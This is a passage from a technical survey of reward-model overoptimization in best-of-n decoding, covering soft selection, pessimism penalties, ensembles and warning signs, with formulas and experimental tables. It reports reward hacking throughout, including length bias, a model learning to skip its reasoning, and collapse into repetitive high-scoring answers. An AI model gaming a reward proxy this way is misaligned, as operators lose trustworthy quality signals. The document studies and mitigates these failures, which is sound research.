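where $r_i$ is its proxy score. At $w = 0$ the choice is random, which is the same as using the reference model, and as $w$ grows the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. (Some papers use the temperature $1/w$ instead, so a larger setting can mean weaker optimization.) With more samples, the output approaches the tilted distribution. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(w/2)/n$. With 100 samples that is 0.014 nats for $w = 2$, but for $w = 10$ the bound is useful only with many thousands of samples.

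Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, has one setting instead of two. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, draws that many responses, and returns the highest-scoring one. The percentile of the returned response has the density

$$q(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u - 1)}$$

A larger $\mu$ means more samples on average and stronger optimization. For the same average percentile, the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats.

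In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test, with the top 5% of scores corrupted, soft best-of-n with the best $w$ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 samples onward. The comparison is with best-of-n at the same $n$, though, and an operator who knows the true scores could also just draw fewer samples. The example with the worthless 5% shows how much this matters:

| Method | Setting | Average true reward |
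|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n = 50$ | 0.07 |
| Best-of-n | $n = 4$ (best) | 0.62 |
| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu = 3.5$ (best) | 0.60 |
| Soft best-of-n, very many samples | $w = 4.6$ on percentiles (best) | 0.59 |

Soft selection corrects for drawing too many samples, but here drawing only four samples works slightly better and takes much less computation. Soft best-of-n is also harder to tune, because HedgeTune's estimates for it were numerically unstable and no theorem guarantees a single peak.

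The advantage of soft selection is that $w$ limits the pressure however many samples the decoder draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that when scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

$$\ln \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-w}}$$

This is below $w$ for every $n$. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much more common any one response can become, so with $w = 2$ no exploit can be more than 7.4 times as common as in ordinary samples.

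Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, here the gap in true reward between soft best-of-n and always returning the best possible response:

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_w}\left(\sqrt{C_p} + \sqrt{C_t}\right) + \sqrt{2\ln\left(1 + \frac{C_p - 1}{n}\right)} + \frac{\ln C_t}{w}$$

The error $\varepsilon_w$ is close to the proxy's average squared error when $w$ is small, and rises to its largest squared error as $w$ grows. $C_p$ is one divided by the probability that the reference model generates the response the proxy scores highest, and $C_t$ is the same for the truly best response. Raising $w$ increases the first term and shrinks the last. Softening can therefore improve the bound if the proxy makes rare, large errors, while ordinary best-of-n gives a better bound if the proxy is exact. The bound explains the trade-off but can't be used to set $w$ in practice, because the first term can easily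 exceed 1, which is the full range of the reward. If the reference model generates each of those two responses once in a million draws, this happens unless $\sqrt{\varepsilon_w}$ is below 0.0005.

In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language-model judge rated the answers. With a weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large $n$, and softening the choice reduced the fall. Using a stronger reward model helped far more than softening. It raised the scores from about 0.5 to above 0.8, while all the scores with the weak one stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

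Gains were also modest in the robot experiment. With 75 candidates and the best of four tested values of $w$, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one simulator error, from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, and from 44.5% to 45.8% for a third. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so even the four-point gains could partly be chance. The best $w$ also differed between errors.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends calibration to several settings at once. It scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the reference model's log-probability and one or more reward models, then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true reward of the selected responses. A weight can become negative if a scorer gives higher scores to worse answers. The robot study used this method with separate weights for safety and task progress. In the human-interaction tasks, using soft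 selection with 75 candidates, it raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. But across all the held-out cases, the same weights barely helped with that simulator error and made results worse for another.

### A budget from the amount of preference data

More preference data makes a reward model more reliable, so it should be able to withstand more optimization. Aouad and colleagues derive how much more. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of those responses relevant. If the training data contains $M$ comparisons and the decoder stays within $K$ nats of the reference model, the average gain in true reward is at most

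$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The reference model's samples don't depend on reward, so their rewards are normally distributed. A standard inequality limits the gain of any decoder within the budget to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second bound comes from the data, because the labels contain no information about responses outside the $M$ pairs, and choosing such a response gains nothing on average. The pairs contain at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Even choosing the best of that many normal draws gains only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$.

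Aouad and colleagues show that a decoder can come close to this limit. Their decoder compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives their full ranking. It then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ones and returns the highest-ranked. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using its preferences to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. With clean labels, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It explained 95% to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones.

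The fit rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained only 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy. It hardly distinguishes $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, which explained 99.0% and 99.2%. The experiment also used the gold scores to locate each peak, so it didn't test whether the formula can be used to choose a budget in advance.

The formula suggests a budget of about $K = \ln(pM)$, since further divergence can't bring further gains once the data limit applies. Setting this equal to the best-of-n divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives a number of samples. These are the results for 300,000 comparisons:

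| Share of responses relevant to a prompt, $p$ | Budget $K$ (nats) | Samples $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | about 815,000 |
| 0.001 | 5.7 | about 810 |
| 0.0001 | 3.4 | about 80 |

The answer depends almost entirely on $p$, which represents how well preferences about one prompt carry over to another and can't be observed directly. The law is therefore more useful for adjusting a setting that an operator has already calibrated. Ten times as much data would support up to ten times as many samples, or only about three times as many if the achievable bound, which contains $\sqrt{M}$ instead of $M$, is the accurate one. Even so, with $p = 0.001$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the upper bound on the gain by only 18%.

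### Warning signs between calibrations

An operator can't recalibrate every day, so it helps to watch for signs that the setting has become too strong. The most direct sign is a growing gap between proxy scores and trusted scores on a small stream of responses. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, tracks both the correlation between the two scores over a recent window and the rise in the proxy score minus a scaled rise in the true reward. The scale is fitted early in the run, when the two are assumed to move together.

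Best-of-n selection lowers the correlation between score and quality, even when it improves the answers. If quality and scoring error are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 among all responses but about 0.48 among the winners of best-of-16. An operator should therefore compare the correlation with its value at calibration for the same $n$, not with 1.

Changes in length are easier to monitor. Reward models' bias toward length, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) counts as a form of reward hacking, tends to make answers longer. But answers can also get shorter. In a training run in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), responses first grew very long while the reward dropped. They then shrank to nine tokens and the reward recovered, because the model had learned to skip its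 reasoning.

Uniform answers are another sign of optimizing too hard. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 research ideas sampled late in training. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a test-time training run in which the standard deviation of response length fell to between 600 and 800. With a reward for varied lengths, it stayed between 1,200 and 1,400. Agreement isn't always bad, though, since good answers to a mathematics problem should agree.

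All these cases come from training, where the model changes. One check is easy to apply to best-of-n because it examines ordinary samples. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts a model's responses into ten groups by a teacher model's score, then compares correctness, length and repetition across the groups. In a healthy run, the top group was correct most often and had no severe repetition. In a run that collapsed, the teacher gave high scores to rare responses that were very long and repetitive. If an operator found such responses in the top group, a larger $n$ would return them more often.

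Distance from the reference model is useful mainly for guided decoders, gradient methods and trained models, where a sudden rise can show that the optimizer has found something unusual. It adds nothing for best-of-$n$, because the standard formula depends only on $n$, not on how good the scorer is. Hidden states might provide another sign. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the hidden states of overoptimized responses differed clearly from those of normal ones, but each group had only eight responses.

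These studies describe runs that went wrong but don't establish how often the same signs appear in runs that go well, so an operator can't tell how many alarms would be false. Gui and colleagues did test three measures to see which best predicted when a cap on $n$ would help on new data. The last column gives the chance that a measure ranks such a case above one where a cap wouldn't clearly help.

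| Measure | Needs true scores | Ranks the cases correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the top eighth, relative to the average | Yes | 98% |
| How often the proxy ranks pairs correctly | Yes | 97% |
| Spread of the highest proxy scores | No | 36% |

Only nine of the 130 cases needed a cap, so the difference between the first two measures means little. The third measure, the only one that works without true scores, did no better than guessing. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses a more refined measure of the same kind, which estimates how strongly to select for each prompt using only the highest proxy scores. Gui and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison because their data lacked some of the information it needs.

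## Correcting the score for its own errors

Reducing the optimization strength protects against overrated answers, but it also loses some good ones, because the setting treats all high scores alike. If a program can estimate which scores are unreliable, the decoder can lower only those and keep optimizing. Researchers call this pessimism. Instead of ranking answers by the scorer's best guess, the decoder ranks them by a deliberately low estimate:

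$$r_{\text{low}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,a(y)$$

Here $a(y)$ estimates how uncertain the score is, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In this example, three answers compete:

| Answer | Score | Uncertainty | Corrected score, $\lambda = 1$ | Corrected score, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary best-of-n returns A. With $\lambda = 1$, A drops to last place and the decoder returns B. With $\lambda = 2$, it returns C, even though B is probably better if the scorer is right on average. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore needs calibration, as $n$ does. The correction helps only if $a(y)$ is large for the answers the scorer overrates.

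### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar a response is. Their method, caution, reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning program for reaching situations that it can't yet predict. It has four steps:

1. The language model answers a set of ordinary prompts, and the reward model reads the answers.
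2. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on those answers.
3. For each new response, the program computes the squared difference between the predicted and actual hidden states.
4. The decoder subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and returns the response with the highest result.

The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. It can be trained without human labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K questions, then used it on three benchmarks, including BigBench-Hard's reasoning tasks. Each table cell gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

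| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the corrected score with 512 samples beats the plain reward model at its best $n$, so an operator couldn't get the same benefit by using the plain model with fewer samples. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with more samples, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard, the corrected score still lost 7.5 points.

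On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone ended with higher accuracy than the corrected score. The predictor learned only what this model's answers to school arithmetic usually look like, not which answers are correct. If ignoring the reward model improves accuracy, its scores must be misleading among the responses that could rank first. Yu and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar, harder problems the reward model relies on surface features that only resemble good reasoning. If so, tuning the penalty weight is less useful than improving the reward model or dropping it.

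Even the successful corrections on GSM8K relied mostly on the penalty. In the experiments that vary the penalty's weight, a weight of 1 removes the reward model entirely, which implies a weighted average of the penalty and the reward. The best weights were 0.6 to 0.8, so the penalty counted 1.5 to 4 times as much as the reward.

Part of the gain may come from answer format. The prompt required a marker before the final number. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the marker first among 1,000 responses, and the correction moved it to 996th. A short, correct response with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out wrongly formatted answers on easy problems. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, where many questions offer only a few options, also suggests that the evaluation failed to parse many of the chosen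 answers. Discarding wrongly formatted responses before applying the reward model would be a useful baseline, but the published comparison lacks it.

How well the penalty works depends on what the predictor learns to reproduce. When the target was a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for caution. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but led to final accuracy one to four points lower, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

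Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. As $n$ grows, caution's shortfall from a perfect scorer becomes a negligible share of the reward that scorer would achieve, while best-of-n's shortfall remains a fixed share. But the model assumes normal distributions, under which plain best-of-n also keeps improving, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline that caution is meant to prevent.

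### Limiting how far any response can rise

Inference-time pessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, doesn't estimate uncertainty for each response. It aims at the distribution

$$q(y) = p(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(y) - c}{\beta},\ 0\right\}$$

where $p$ is the reference model and the threshold $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses scoring below $c$ have no chance, and above it the multiplier grows in a straight line, not exponentially as in the tilted distribution. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. If three equally likely responses score 0, 0.5 and 1, then $\beta = 0.5$ gives them probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and $\beta = 0.25$ gives 0, 1/6 and 5/6.

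This distribution maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

Because the ratio is squared, the penalty is large when a very rare response becomes a common one. Penalizing the divergence also lowers the scorer's worst-case average error on responses from $q$. If the average squared error on ordinary responses is $\varepsilon^2$, the average error on responses from $q$ is at most $\sqrt{(1 + 2D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon^2}$.

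The algorithm first draws $N$ responses and uses their scores to estimate $c$. It then goes through samples one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. The average number of draws this takes is about equal to the largest possible multiplier. Increasing $N$ makes the estimate of $c$ more accurate without adding optimization pressure, so a large $N$ is safe.

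For a fixed $\beta$ and a large enough $N$, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient from their analysis of best-of-n. With the best $\beta$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case. The guarantee sets a floor, so it doesn't promise steady improvement. Huang and colleagues note that performance can still fall with $N$ if it starts above the floor.

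Choosing $\beta$ badly can still cause overoptimization. In the earlier example where the 5% of responses that the scorer rates highest are worthless, an unlimited number of samples gives these results, with percentiles as scores:

| $\beta$ | Largest increase in a response's probability | Chance of a worthless response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10% | 0.57 |
| 0.135 (best) | 3.8-fold | 18% | 0.65 |
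| 0.02 | 10-fold | 44% | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 20-fold | 75% | 0.23 |

The best setting does slightly better than best-of-4, which averages 0.62. Finding it still requires true scores.

Huang and colleagues included this algorithm in their experiments with four reward models on three benchmarks. It had a higher average than best-of-8,192 in 8 of the 12 combinations, but the margins of error overlapped in all but one. The exception was GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where pessimism raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to a single sample, while best-of-8,192 lowered it. They tuned $\beta$ for each combination but left $n$ fixed, which favors their method. They attribute the small differences to the right-or-wrong questions, on which best-of-n has little theoretical disadvantage.

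### Whether pessimism is too cautious

Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on inference-time pessimism, call the method overly conservative because it limits all rare responses in the same way, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. They also point out that it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. Extra computation may bring little benefit because, at the best $\beta$ in the table, the algorithm accepts a response after about four draws on average, even if the budget allows thousands.

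*Best-of-Tails* tested this charge in 2026 by running best-of-n, soft best-of-n and pessimism on the same samples. The experiments covered GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models and four reward models, and used up to 1,024 samples. The first two methods typically improved and then declined, while pessimism stopped improving early. The paper's own method adjusts the multiplier for each prompt:

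$$m(y) = \left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is a straight line. The method moves $\alpha$ towards 2 when many of a prompt's responses score close to the maximum. It reached higher true rewards than pessimism without the late decline of best-of-n. The method's estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, according to the paper.

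The comparison may understate what pessimism can do. *Best-of-Tails* writes its multiplier as proportional to the score, without the threshold $c$. In the three-response example, that formula returns the best response at most two-thirds of the time, while the original formula returns it every time once $\beta$ is 1/6 or less. If the experiments used the formula without the threshold, the early plateau comes partly from that omission.

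Yu and colleagues ran another comparison on GSM8K. Caution held up better at large $n$ than chi-squared pessimism, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson. Combining caution with any of these was about as stable as using it alone. Neither comparison includes reward-model ensembles or the similarity term below.

### Asking several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score answer A at 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five score answer B at 1.5. The mean ranks A higher, 1.8 to 1.5. The lowest score ranks B higher, and so does the variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, which lowers A's score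 to 0.52.

The lowest score is meaningful only if the models share a zero point, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. If one model scores two answers 10 and 12 and another scores them 3 and 1, the minimum comes from the second model both times, so the first has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

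Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds and drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but with noisy labels the gold score still declined when responses were chosen by the ensemble's mean. These gains were measured at the largest $n$, so part of the improvement comes from avoiding a decline that a smaller $n$ would also have avoided.

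Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, including on responses they overrated.

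Ensembles therefore worked better when their members differed in pretraining. In a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the summary selected by such an ensemble higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% when a single model selected the summary.

The members of an ensemble shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share of helpful-assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the members had the same bias, so combining them didn't help.

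In a simple model of a reward-model ensemble, each member's score is the true reward plus an error shared by all members and an independent error of its own. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the independent errors by a factor of five but leaves the shared error unchanged. The shared error also doesn't affect how much the members disagree, so a variance penalty can't detect it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members can extrapolate the same small preference, such as one for slightly longer summaries.

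Ensembles that use less computation probably share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that attach several output layers to one network, train small add-on matrices for each member, or average the members' weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one network performed about as well as three separate reward models in reinforcement learning. Sharing the network saves most of the computation, but members built on one pretrained network inherit its mistakes.

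### Preferring answers that resemble the others

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, penalize responses that differ in content from the rest of the sample. Their decoder maximizes

$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} U(y, y')$$

where $U$ is the similarity between two responses and the sum runs over all $n$ samples. The second term comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that returns the sample most similar to the others on average. Here a larger $\beta$ weakens the optimization of the reward. With $\beta = 2$, a response with a score of 2.4 and an average similarity of 0.3 totals 3.0, and loses to one with a score of 2.0 and a similarity of 0.7, which totals 3.4.

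A KL penalty would count two wordings of the same sentence as entirely different responses. The similarity term instead compares embeddings of whole responses, which reflect their meaning. In Jinnai and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty rarely improved on plain best-of-n.

They drew up to 128 responses from each of two language models and used three proxy reward models. The proxies' rankings agreed only weakly with the gold model's (correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). The combined method had lower proxy scores than best-of-n but higher gold scores in most settings. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales. About ten prompts with gold scores were enough to find a good $\beta$.

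Yu and colleagues object that the computation grows with the square of the number of samples, and Jinnai and colleagues also list this as a limitation. The objection applies to similarity measures that need a separate calculation for every pair of responses. With cosine similarity, which these experiments used, a program can scale every embedding to length one, average them, and compare each response with that average, so the computation grows only in proportion to $n$.

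The more serious weakness is that typical answers aren't always good. If only 5% of a model's answers to a hard problem are right, the similarity term usually favors the wrong ones. Caution has the same weakness when a correct solution uses an unusual method.

### Gradients and the choice of remedy

Researchers have tested these remedies only on sampled responses and, for ensembles, in reinforcement learning. The results may not carry over to a decoder that takes gradient steps on the answer. Such a decoder can follow the gradient of caution's penalty as well as that of the reward, and may find strange text on which the predictor happens to be accurate. It can also raise every ensemble member's score at once. The guarantee for inference-time pessimism assumes samples from the reference model, so it doesn't apply to text constructed by an optimizer.

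For best-of-n, the choice depends on which errors the operator expects:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Data it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | High scores for unfamiliar responses | Unlabeled typical responses, plus true scores to set the weight | Training a predictor and running it on every response |
| Inference-time pessimism | Large errors on rare responses | True scores to set $\beta$ | Little beyond sampling |
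| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Chance errors from fine-tuning and noisy labels | The original preference data | Training and running several reward models |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | The same, plus some errors inherited from pretraining | The original preference data and a pretraining corpus | Pretraining several networks as well |
| Minimum Bayes risk term | High scores for responses unlike the other samples | About ten prompts with trusted scores | Embedding and comparing the responses |

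None of these remedies reliably corrects an error that is common in ordinary answers and shared by all the reward models. A typical answer with this mistake has a low prediction error, resembles the other samples, and gets a similar score from every member of an ensemble. Correcting the mistake requires preference data that covers it, or a check that doesn't depend on the reward model.
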